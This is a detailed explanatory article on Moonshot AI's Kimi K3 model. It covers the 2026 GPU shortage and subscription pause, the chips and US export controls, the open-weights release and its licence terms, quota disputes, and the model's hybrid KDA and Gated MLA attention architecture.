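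*月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reprinted the full notice to Chinese users. Moonshot promised to devote its current capacity to existing subscribers, leave their benefits unchanged, and open more places as new hardware arrived. It also apologised for disappointing people who had been looking forward to K3. In a more casual English statement on X, the company wrote, "Our GPUs are feeling it," according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

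The demand had increased Moonshot AI's revenue. The company's president, Zhang Yutong, said on 18 July that annualised revenue had risen more on 17 July than on any other day in the company's history.

The pause covered only new consumer subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026). Moonshot kept offering K3 through its API, so the Chinese notice's statement that all capacity was reserved for subscribers cannot be literally true. Moonshot had a commercial reason to treat the two groups differently. API customers pay for every token, so heavier use brings in more money, while subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much of their quota they use.

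The change confused many existing subscribers, and Moonshot apologised again the next day, this time for its unclear explanations. Moonshot AI's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) said that their old plans still existed and would renew automatically. People who had switched off automatic renewal could also renew, and subscribers could move up a tier, for example from 199 to 699 yuan a month. Moonshot was still building the functions for manual renewals and upgrades, and told anyone with a problem to contact customer service.

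Moonshot also planned to sell Kimi Code to new subscribers separately from the chatbot, phone apps and Kimi Work, which would let it match its hardware more closely to each kind of use. By 20 July it was revising this proposal in response to users' questions. Neither notice gave a date for reopening sales or a price for the new plans.

### Why K3 needs so much hardware

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold, so a provider has to spread them over many chips to answer even one question. The chips also need memory for the sessions in progress.

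Splitting the model across chips makes the connections between them important. The 16 experts that the router picks for a token may be on different chips, and their results have to come back before the next layer can start. K3 therefore runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections, which is why Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more.

A group also needs many users at once to work efficiently. Before a chip can use an expert, it has to read that expert's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one token as for several. Suppose the group is serving 100 sessions and generating one token for each. In each layer the router makes 1,600 assignments, fewer than two for each of the 896 experts, so the chips spend most of their time reading weights. With 5,600 sessions, each expert receives 100 tokens on average, and the chips get much more done per read. This favours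 large providers, but it also means they have to add capacity in big blocks, so a few spare chips would not have helped Moonshot much.

The work itself also required a lot of computing. Moonshot had advertised K3 for long agent tasks. In one launch example, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests, and over 1,100 further data requests from a terminal, to build an interactive history of one part of the chip industry. In another, it ran more than 20 sub-agents at the same time to analyze gravitational waves. Even an average office task in AA-Briefcase took as much output as 240 chat replies of 500 tokens each. Forecasts based on the number of users could therefore have been badly wrong if more of those users than expected were running agents.

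Moonshot could not yet reduce the computing load by offering a reasoning setting below max, so even easy questions triggered long chains of reasoning.

According to Shen, many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The crowding, the chips or the size of the model may have been responsible, and users' impressions are not enough to tell these causes apart.

### The chips Moonshot has named

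Moonshot's launch post does not say which chips trained K3 or which run it for customers. It mentions chips only in connection with tests and demonstrations.

| Chip | What Moonshot used it for |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | The SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench tests |
| Nvidia "Hopper GPUs", at first listed as the H200 | The kernel-optimisation test |
| A GPU "from an alternative vendor" | The kernel-optimisation test |
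| Nvidia L20 | Speed tests of the MiniTriton compiler |

These tests needed few chips compared with a service open to the public, so they show only that Moonshot had access to each type. Still, Moonshot probably used the H20 instead of the faster H100 because H20s were more readily available to it.

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but more memory, which is also slightly faster. This makes it poor for training but fairly good for generating text, where chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory. Moonshot could reasonably serve K3 on H20s, but the launch post does not confirm that it does.

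The unnamed vendor could be one of several Chinese companies, though the description also fits the American company AMD. Moonshot had K3 speed up the company's own attention designs on this vendor's chip, which suggests that someone intended to run the model there. Moonshot may have wanted to use the chip itself or to help outside providers use it. It says it chose K3's number formats for "broad hardware compatibility", which fits either explanation.

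Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia H800s, which is the best clue in its earlier publications to the chips it used to train K3. It could have used H800s again, but K3 is nearly three times as large as K2, and Moonshot raised a great deal of money between the two models.

Much of Moonshot's capacity appears to be rented. 钛媒体's *Kimi 半年三次道歉*, an article from 2 November, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba, one of its investors, to use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips. The cluster reportedly provides a considerable part of Moonshot's computing power. It has enough chips for about 310 groups of 64, but Moonshot also needs chips to train its next models and run experiments. The account does not give the chip type or the cluster's location, so it is not evidence that Moonshot rents capacity abroad.

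### American export controls

American export controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as advanced chips, so they limit both what Moonshot can get from Nvidia and how good the Chinese alternatives are.

The United States has changed its rules on exporting Nvidia's chips to China several times. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first limits, introduced in October 2022, but a year later the government barred that chip too. Nvidia then made the H20 and L20 for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 it started considering applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

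Chinese companies have been able to buy several models of Hopper chip legally at various times, so Moonshot's use of such chips is not by itself evidence that anyone broke the rules. Moonshot did not state in the launch post whether it bought or rented them, or when.

Shen presented the pause in subscriptions as a sign that Chinese developers have difficulty serving users around the world. The export controls probably made the shortage harder to fix, because Moonshot could not just order more of Nvidia's best chips. But Moonshot had also underestimated demand by a wide margin, and even a company with unrestricted access to chips would need time to install them. American developers ration their services too. At the end of October, OpenAI doubled the usage limits on some of its most expensive plans after subscribers complained about a cut, according to 钛媒体.

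### Other companies' hardware

Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that a developer short of computing power can gain a competitive advantage from other companies' computing power in this way.

In an early example, the programming platform GitHub added K3 to its Copilot assistant on 6 August. Copilot sends K3 requests to Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, according to GitHub (2026). These requests therefore use none of Moonshot's capacity. 钛媒体 also describes reported talks in August and September about selling K3 through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It suggests that supplying these companies suits Moonshot's resources much better than serving millions of subscribers directly.

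This does little for Kimi subscribers, though. Some may switch to another provider and free up capacity for the rest, but Moonshot still has to find the hardware to run its own apps.

### Quotas and apologies in the autumn

A Kimi subscription has a limited quota. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Membership Credit System Update*, which predates K3, says that credits reset every month and there may also be limits within a five-hour or seven-day window. If the credits run out during a task, Kimi finishes it but does not start another.

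Such a system is easy to understand when each question uses a similar amount of computing. It is much less predictable with agents, because one short instruction can lead to a few model calls or to hundreds. Users had complained since early 2026 that their quotas ran out too quickly. On 10 August Moonshot changed Kimi's memory feature without notice, and the new version used up paid quota by reading through conversations in the background.

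The complaints grew after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on 24 October. 钛媒体 reports that new ones began within 12 hours. A subscriber on the 199-yuan plan asked the model to review a software project's architecture. It started five sub-agents, which used up the five-hour allowance in well under half an hour. Another user asked for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of language models. The model worked for an hour and 47 minutes and used 87% of the allowance.

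A third user said that 199 yuan lasted a month with DeepSeek and a day with Kimi. That comparison is rough, because DeepSeek charges by the token and the two models may not have been doing the same work. These three individual complaints don't show how often an ordinary subscriber ran out.

Independent measurements suggest that K3.1 Pro used a lot of tokens. It produced about 150 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for the models tested. Moonshot had cut its API prices by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. At those prices, a task that needs about 50% more tokens costs the same as before. One long-standing subscriber compared the two models and concluded that the overall cost had hardly changed.

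Moonshot apologised in the early hours of 26 October, accepting that the rate limits and unnecessary use of quota were its own fault and that it should have fixed them sooner, as 凤凰网科技's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026) reported. Every current subscriber got back 25% of the monthly quota, or about a week's use. Someone who had used 60% would go back to 35%, and someone who had used 15% would go back to zero. Because the problem was partly due to how it had set up the model, and not only to the difficulty of users' tasks, Moonshot also changed the settings to reduce needless sub-agents and overlong answers.

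钛媒体 counted this as Kimi's third apology in half a year but did not list the other two. The notices of 19 and 20 July are the most likely candidates because both contain apologies.

Complaints continued after the refund. In the following days, subscribers who still had quota often could not use it. They saw a message that Kimi was at peak load and that they should try again later or upgrade for faster service, though some had already upgraded once. More quota could not help these users while the hardware was full, and it may have lengthened the queues by allowing everyone to send more requests.

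## The release of the weights and the licence on 27 July 2026

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised at launch. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without Moonshot's crowded servers, although most large hosting companies first needed an agreement with Moonshot.

### What Moonshot published

The weights fill 96 files. They total 1,560,936,091,448 bytes, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs. Moonshot AI also published a 47-page technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It put six software repositories online under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both standard open-source licences with few conditions.

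| Item | Purpose | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Running and modifying K3 | Kimi K3 License |
| FlashKDA | Fast GPU kernels for K3's new form of attention | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
| MoonEP | Sharing the experts' work evenly among chips | MIT |
| AgentENV | Running many agents in isolated virtual machines | MIT |
| MiniTriton and the chip design | Demonstrations that K3 wrote itself | MIT or Apache 2.0 |

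In mixture-of-experts models, the router often sends many tokens to experts on one chip and few to experts on another, so the second chip has to wait for the first. Moonshot AI's *MoonEP* describes how the MoonEP library solves this by copying busy experts onto other chips during the run, so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. Open Source For You (2026) dates the library's release to 29 July, two days after the weights. Moonshot released AgentENV jointly with the open-source group kvcache-ai, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

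Outsiders had already improved some of this code. After the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, adopted FlashKDA, an independent programmer named Shikhar Mishra made a faster version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Within a day, the vLLM team tested his changes on newer chips and added them to vLLM.

Moonshot did not publish the training data or all the code needed to repeat the training. It also appears to have withheld the base model, the version from before the model was trained to follow instructions and use tools. Moonshot released both a base model and a finished one with *Kimi K2*, but its model card for K3 describes only the finished model. Without the base model, researchers cannot measure what the later training changed, and a company that wants to train its own kind of assistant has to start from one that Moonshot has already trained.

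### How much memory K3 needs

Most of K3's weights are in a format called MXFP4. Each weight takes 4 bits, which is enough for 16 values, and every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale that multiplies all of them. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits.

At that rate, 2.78 trillion weights would take up about 1.48 TB. The download is some 80 GB larger because Moonshot AI compressed only the experts that the router chooses from. It left the attention layers, the shared experts, the single dense layer, the output layer and the image encoder at higher precision, 16 bits per weight for most of them.

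The file size almost exactly matches the size calculated from K3's published dimensions. Each of 92 layers has 896 routed experts, and each expert has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or about 33 million weights in total.

| Part | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2.72 trillion | 4.25 | 1.45 TB |
| Everything else | about 57 billion | 16 | 0.11 TB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | | 1.56 TB |

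AI servers usually contain eight GPUs. The newest eight-GPU servers can hold K3 but most of those in use cannot, although some reports claimed that none could.

| Hardware | Memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.13 TB | Too small |
| 8 Nvidia B200s | 1.54 TB | Too small by about 25 GB |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | 2.30 TB | 0.74 TB |
| 16 Nvidia H200s | 2.26 TB | 0.70 TB |
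| 32 Nvidia H100s | 2.72 TB | 1.16 TB |
| 16 Nvidia B200s | 3.07 TB | 1.51 TB |

The figures for eight B200s and eight B300s come from Spheron, another company that rents out GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, as the easiest way to run the model, though it describes K3 as barely fitting. CoreWeave, a large American provider, runs K3 on as few as eight GB300s, so a rack of 72 can hold up to nine copies. Owners of older hardware need at least two machines. vLLM's recipe for K3 uses two with H200s, and a guide from Lambda uses two with B200s.

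The confusion may have arisen because Moonshot never published a minimum, as Northflank (2026) noted. It only recommended 64 or more chips, to run the model efficiently for many users. A large group makes better use of each chip's time and also saves memory. Eight separate B300 machines would each need their own copy of the weights. The copies would fill 12.5 TB of the combined 18.4 TB, leaving 5.9 TB for users' sessions. If the same 64 chips worked as one group with a single copy, up to 16.9 TB would be free, nearly three times as much. In practice the gain is smaller, because large groups usually duplicate some parts of the model.

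Hyperstack showed that K3 also runs on older chips, such as the H100. It linked four machines, each with eight H100s, over ordinary Ethernet and had a working server 11 minutes after starting the software. The H100 cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so the software expands the weights to 16 bits during each multiplication, which takes extra time but hardly any extra memory.

In this set-up, the server advertised K3's full million-token window but had reserved memory for only 140,352 tokens across all sessions, a limit that Hyperstack's guide plays down. The reserved memory took up 3.62 GB on each card, and only about 10 GB more was free. A single million-token session would have needed about 27 GB on each card at the same precision.

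Renting the 32 chips costs $64 an hour at Hyperstack's reduced rate for spare capacity, which the company can take back when it needs it. The same money buys about 4.3 million output tokens from Moonshot's API. Ignoring input tokens, the cluster would have to produce nearly 1,200 tokens a second to match the API's price, so renting one makes sense only with many users or a strong need for privacy.

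### The Kimi K3 License

The licence permits anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, distribute, sell and fine-tune the model, and to build new models from it. Moonshot AI attaches five clauses to this permission.

Clause 1 requires users to keep the copyright notice with every copy and to obey the law.

Clause 2 applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", the licence's term for selling access to language models. A company offers this if it lets outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data, for instance through an API. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

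The $20 million figure includes all of the group's revenue, however little comes from K3, and the agreement has to cover more than hosting. Amazon would need one even to run K3 inside a shopping assistant, because it sells access to models, while a retailer of the same size that did not sell access would not need one. The clause also excludes products that use a model only within particular features or a harness, as many programming tools do, and services that only pass requests on to someone else's copy.

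Under clause 3, a commercial product that uses K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Far fewer companies reach this revenue threshold than the one in clause 2, which is $20 million per year.

Clause 4 makes two exceptions to clauses 2 and 3. The first is for internal use, as when a bank runs K3 for its own staff, but the company must not give outsiders access to the model or its outputs. A consultancy that sent its clients reports written by K3 would not qualify, though it would need the exception only if it also sold access to models or had a product above the thresholds in clause 3. The second exception is for anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a hosting company that Moonshot has certified.

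In clause 5 Moonshot offers no warranty and accepts no liability, for the model or for anything it produces.

K2's licence was much simpler. It added one condition to the MIT licence, a requirement to display the model's name, which applied above the same two thresholds. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, lists it as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and classes it as permissive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the unmodified MIT licence.

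| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the copyright notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Display the model's name | No | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | The same, with exceptions |
| Agreement needed to sell access | No | No | Above $20 million annual revenue |

The blog Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Interconnected expected Moonshot to get a share of the hosts' revenue from these agreements. Other companies had been earning money from Chinese open models without paying the developers.

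The agreements also make American hosts easier to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading an open model as a transfer of information, which the government may have little power to forbid. A contract with Moonshot, however, is a business transaction. If the United States put the company on a sanctions list, for example, American hosts could no longer legally do business with it.

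### The argument over "open source"

One user on Hugging Face, where Moonshot posted the weights, objected that K3 was open-weight, not open source. The user wanted to see the code behind it. Another replied that K3 was not even open-weight, because a company earning more than $20 million a year needs Moonshot's permission to serve it.

K3 is open-weight because anyone can download the weights, and most businesses can use them without asking permission. The first user was right that it is still not open source. The second user had a valid point about hosting but overstated it.

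Part of the disagreement comes from Moonshot's free use of the word "open". The launch post calls K3 an "open 3T-class model" without specifying what is open, which may be why the Beijing Municipal Government and others called it "open-source". The separate software is open source, because its MIT and Apache licences meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A headline saying that Moonshot open-sourced its infrastructure can therefore be correct, even though it is incorrect to call K3 itself open source.

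Hosting companies have added to the confusion. NVIDIA's page for its trial version of K3 lists a "Modified MIT License", which is the name of K2's licence. Databricks, a data-processing company, describes the Kimi models it offers as proprietary. Its terms also bar customers from using the models or their outputs to build competing AI systems, a restriction that is not in the Kimi K3 License. A customer who uses K3 through a host may therefore have fewer rights than someone who downloads it.

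### Hosting by other companies

vLLM thanked Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal as hosting partners in its release-day post. Most of the early hosts that Willison counted matched Moonshot's prices, so customers gained a choice of supplier but not, at first, a much lower price. If the hosts do pay Moonshot a share of their revenue, they have less room to undercut it.

Outside hosts may be able to run K3 faster than Moonshot does. In single-user tests, vLLM generated 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen, while Artificial Analysis measured about 41 from Moonshot's own service. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because a busy service is slower for each user than a single-user test.

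Adding a second, much smaller model raised vLLM's speeds to 331 and 370. The small model quickly drafts the next seven tokens, and K3 checks them all at once, which takes little longer than producing one token. K3 keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. Inferact, a company that worked on the vLLM release, trained the draft model and made it freely available.

The speed-up depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on programming and similar tasks but only 2.6 on creative writing. vLLM's published commands show that it measured the threefold increase on predictable text, so the speed-up should be smaller for creative writing.

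The downloaded model appears to be as capable as the one behind Moonshot's API. vLLM scored it at 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, against Moonshot's 93.5%, a difference of less than one question. However, vLLM warned that K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format that vLLM's software does not recognise. The harness then receives an empty request, so vLLM advises hosts to check for empty requests and retry.

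Users often compress open models to fit them on smaller machines, but K3 can be compressed less than most because Moonshot already stores its experts at about 4 bits per weight. Moonshot's model card lists no smaller version. Reducing the experts to 2 bits per weight, plus the shared scales, would shrink the model to about 0.88 TB, which would fit on eight H200s, but the coarser rounding would probably make its answers worse.

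## How Kimi K3 is built

Kimi K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and updates that list in 93 successive layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It then passes the token through a second network, which is a mixture of experts in every layer except the first.

Kimi K3 uses two kinds of attention. In 69 layers, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) condenses everything the model has read into a memory of fixed size. In the other 24, Gated MLA keeps a compressed record of every token. The layers are arranged in 23 groups, each with three KDA layers and one Gated MLA layer, and one more Gated MLA layer follows the last group.

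The technical report that Moonshot AI released with the weights sets K3's dimensions against those of K2.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Layers that record every token | 61 | 24 |
| Experts the router chooses from | 384 | 896 |
| Experts it picks per token | 8 | 16 |
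| Shared experts | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers each routed expert receives | 7,168 | 3,584 |

Most of the design had already appeared in smaller models. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter model on which Moonshot first tried KDA. The one new component he lists compresses the experts' input, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has essentially the same component.

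### The cost of ordinary attention

Besides its query and key, each token has a third list of numbers called a value, which holds the information that later tokens can pick up. In K3 each of these lists has 128 numbers in every attention head. An ordinary head compares the query *q* of the current token *t* with the key *k* of every token *i* up to that point, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

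weight(*t*, *i*) = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ / √128) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to *t*)

Its output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The model has to store all the keys and values, and K3 has 96 heads in each layer. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need 49,152 bytes per token per layer. Over 93 layers and 1,048,576 tokens, that is about 4.8 TB for one session, roughly three times the size of K3's weights.

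### A memory of fixed size

KDA belongs to a family of methods called linear attention, which leave out the exponential and the division. Each value's weight is then simply *q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ, and the model can do the arithmetic in a different order:

Σ (*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = *q*ₜᵀ (Σ *k*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ)

The expression *k*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, each the product of one number from the key and one from the value. These tables do not depend on the query, so the model can add each one to a running total, *S*, as it reads, and then discard the key and value. *S* always has 16,384 entries, however long the text is.

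Plain addition makes a poor memory, however. Suppose a document puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday. The model stores both days under nearly the same key, so looking up the meeting returns a mixture of the two. KDA deals with this by fading the old contents and removing what the new key already retrieves before it writes:

*S*ₜ = (I − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) Diag(*α*ₜ) *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

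Diag(*α*ₜ) multiplies each of the 128 rows of the old memory by its own retention rate, between 0 and 1. Each row corresponds to one position, or channel, in the key. The bracket then removes a share *β* of what the current key retrieves from the resulting memory, where *β* is a single number between 0 and 1. The last term adds the new value, also scaled by *β*. The model computes new *α* and *β* for every token and scales keys to length one.

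In a small example of one step, the memory has two rows and one column and starts at 4 and 2. The new token has the key (0.6, 0.8), the value 10, retention rates of 0.5 and 1, and a *β* of 0.5.

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | What the key retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| After decay | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| After erasing | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| After writing | 4.16 | 4.88 | 6.4 |

To look up a key, the model multiplies each row by the matching number in the key and adds the results. After the decay, this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. Erasing subtracts half of 2.8 times the key, which is 0.84 from the first row and 1.12 from the second. Writing adds half of 10 times the key, which is 3 to the first row and 4 to the second. The memory now returns 6.4, halfway between the old answer and the new value. With a *β* of 1, it would return exactly 10.

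KDA's closest predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, erases and writes the same way but uses one retention rate for the whole memory. KDA's separate rates let one row hold a name for a whole document while another clears after a few words. Moonshot tested the difference on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and keeping track of a stack of items. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every sequence length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the first two tasks, it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba-2, which fades its memory but has no erasing step, scored zero on all three tasks once sequences reached 1,024 tokens.

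These tasks suit KDA because each requires the model to discard particular items at particular moments. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing Kimi Linear, which they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with full attention.

### Why K3 limits the decay

Unlike Kimi Linear, K3 sets a lower limit on the retention rate. The natural logarithm of the rate, called the log-decay, always lies between −5 and 0, so a row keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its contents at each token.

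The limit is there for speed. The fastest parts of an AI chip, its matrix units, can only multiply whole tables of numbers by each other. Codepointer puts them at about 990 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's H100, compared with about 67 trillion for the chip's general-purpose units, which also work at higher precision. Updating the memory one token at a time would leave the matrix units idle, so K3's software takes 16 tokens at a time, works out all the links among them together, and updates the memory once. A million-token text then takes 62,500 consecutive steps.

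Within such a chunk, the fraction of what the model wrote at token *i* that remains when it reads at token *j* is the product of the retention rates in between. To account for this across all pairs with one matrix multiplication, the software first computes Γ for each token, which is the product of the rates from the start of the chunk up to that token. The fraction remaining from *i* to *j* is then Γⱼ/Γᵢ, so the software multiplies the query at *j* by Γⱼ and the key at *i* by 1/Γᵢ.

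When Γ is very small, 1/Γ can be too large for BF16, the 16-bit number format K3 uses for this work, which cannot hold anything above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a row kept a ten-thousandth of its contents at each of ten tokens, Γ would be 10⁻⁴⁰ and 1/Γ would be 10⁴⁰. Kimi Linear avoided the problem by computing the links inside these small chunks pair by pair, so that part of the work did not run on the matrix units.

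With K3's limit, the total log-decay over 16 tokens cannot fall below 16 × −5 = −80, so the reciprocal stays below e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits comfortably. With a chunk of 18 tokens, it could reach e⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10³⁹, which would not fit.

The model can no longer erase a row completely at a single token, but this is a very small loss because erasing at the fastest rate for two tokens leaves less than 0.005% of the row.

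### What the other 24 layers do

A memory of this size can store only a limited number of values without mixing them, however well the model manages it. The keys have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can all be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, some keys must overlap, and looking up one also returns a little of another's value.

*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a small example of a conflict that no update rule can resolve. Suppose the first key is the sum of the second and third. If the model reads from a single table linearly, the result for the first key must be the sum of the results for the other two. If the second and third should return "yes" and the first should return "no", at least one answer will be wrong. KDA also reads its memory linearly, so the example applies to it.

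Many of the memory's rows also fade very quickly. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), a paper on adapting this kind of attention to Google's AI chips, measured decay times in the published Kimi Linear models. In the base model, the median was about one token. Only 5% of the rows lasted longer than 180 tokens, and about one in 2,000 lasted longer than a million. K3 may have learned slower decay rates, since it is far larger and computes them differently. But if it resembles Kimi Linear, most of its KDA memory serves the last few words, and a few rows carry information across a long document.

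The Gated MLA layers let K3 go back to an exact earlier token. They use ordinary attention, but for each token, each layer stores only one list of 576 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all 96 heads. The list takes 1,152 bytes, about 1/43 of what storing the keys and values separately for each head would take. DeepSeek introduced this method, and K2 also uses it. The layers are called "gated" because they compute multipliers from the token itself that can scale parts of the attention's output up or down. K3's KDA layers have such a gate too.

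The table compares the memory that one session of 1,048,576 tokens would need under different designs, at two bytes per number.

| Design | Memory for one session |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 93 layers | 4,800 GB |
| MLA in all 93 layers | 112 GB |
| K3: MLA in 24 layers, KDA in 69 | 29 GB |

Replacing 69 MLA layers with KDA therefore saves about 83 GB of memory, or 74%. Together, the KDA layers need only about 0.23 GB. In practice, programs that run language models on servers, such as SGLang, store the KDA memory at higher precision. SGLang's developers put it at 54 MB on each of eight GPUs, or about 0.43 GB in total.

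For sessions shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3 needs more memory than an all-MLA model would, because the KDA memory takes up its full size from the first token. In longer sessions the hybrid saves memory, but by a factor of at most 93/24, or about 3.9, because the memory for the 24 MLA layers still grows with every token. These layers also compare each new token with all the earlier ones. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers and changed the 24 MLA layers so that each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions.

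Unlike most language models, K3 does not number the positions of tokens in any layer. Information about their order comes from the KDA layers, where older contents have gone through more rounds of fading and erasing than recent ones. This is the only information about order that the MLA layers have. Raschka knew of no earlier model near the frontier that used no position numbers at all.

K3's BrowseComp score fell by less than a point when the model kept its whole session in the context window, and Codepointer cites this as direct evidence for the attention design. The result shows that K3 handles very long sessions, but it is weak evidence for KDA in particular, because a model with full attention in every layer might have done just as well, and Moonshot never trained one at this size.

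### What later papers found about KDA

Researchers outside Moonshot have since looked more closely at KDA, partly because other developers were adopting it. Z.ai, for example, used it in GLM-5.3-Flash.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA fades each channel separately but controls each correction with a single number, *β*. It may help to remove a lot of old information while writing only a little, or the reverse, but KDA cannot do either in one step. A newer design, Gated DeltaNet-2, has separate settings for erasing and writing in each channel.

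That flexibility can cause training to fail. In *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models of this newer type on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Three of eight runs from scratch failed, as did four of eight runs of later-stage training. The design looks up old contents along one direction but subtracts them along another, which can make the values in memory grow, and this growth compounds over thousands of tokens. When the researchers replayed one failed run, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent at token 52,736.

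KDA did not show this growth in the same replay. It looks up and subtracts along the same key, so erasing multiplies the part of the memory in that direction by 1 − *β*, which lies between 0 and 1, and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The retention rates are also below 1, so only new writes can make the memory larger. Sharing *β* limits what KDA can express, but it removes one possible cause of failure in a long, expensive training run.

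*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a different limit. Some tasks require a model to update a record step by step, such as tracking the day of the week as a text repeats "the next day" many times. A natural way to store the day is as a point on a circle that moves a seventh of a turn each time. But with retention rates between 0 and 1, a KDA step can only shrink the memory by different amounts in different directions, not rotate it.

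Siems and colleagues removed this restriction by letting the rates go down to −1 and *β* go up to 2. In tests of tracking rearrangements of three or four objects, their version handled sequences longer than those in its training better than standard KDA did. It ran at 96–97% of KDA's speed. In ordinary language modelling, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it did about as well as standard KDA. The limit therefore seems to matter mainly for specialised tasks, at least at that size. K3 also has 24 full-attention layers, which may help it with such tasks in ways the theory for a single KDA layer does not cover.

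The same experiments give KDA some independent support. The modified version outperformed a standard transformer, and plain KDA did about as well.

### Attention Residuals

KDA and MLA carry information between tokens. Attention Residuals (AttnRes) change how information about a single token moves through the layers.

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. The input to layer *l* is therefore

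*h* = *e* + *F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₗ₋₁

where *e* is the token's initial representation and each *F* is the output of one earlier layer. Every output counts equally, and a late layer receives only the sum. If layer 90 would benefit from something layer 5 worked out, it has to recover it from a total that contains more than 80 later additions.

With AttnRes, each layer takes a weighted average instead:

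*h* = *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *b*₀ is the initial representation and the other *b*s are earlier results. To find the weights, the layer scores each *b* by comparing it with a list of numbers it learned in training, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, as ordinary attention does. If three earlier results score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer uses the same learned list for every token, but the earlier results vary from token to token, so the weights do too.

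If K3 kept the output of every layer, it would have to hold 93 lists of 7,168 numbers for each token by the last layer. During training it would also have to send many of them between machines, because different machines handle different layers. K3 therefore groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine. Within a block it adds the outputs in the usual way, and it keeps only the total for each finished block. A layer in the last block can draw on nine items: the initial representation, seven block totals and the sum so far in its own block. It cannot use the output of a single layer from an earlier block separately.

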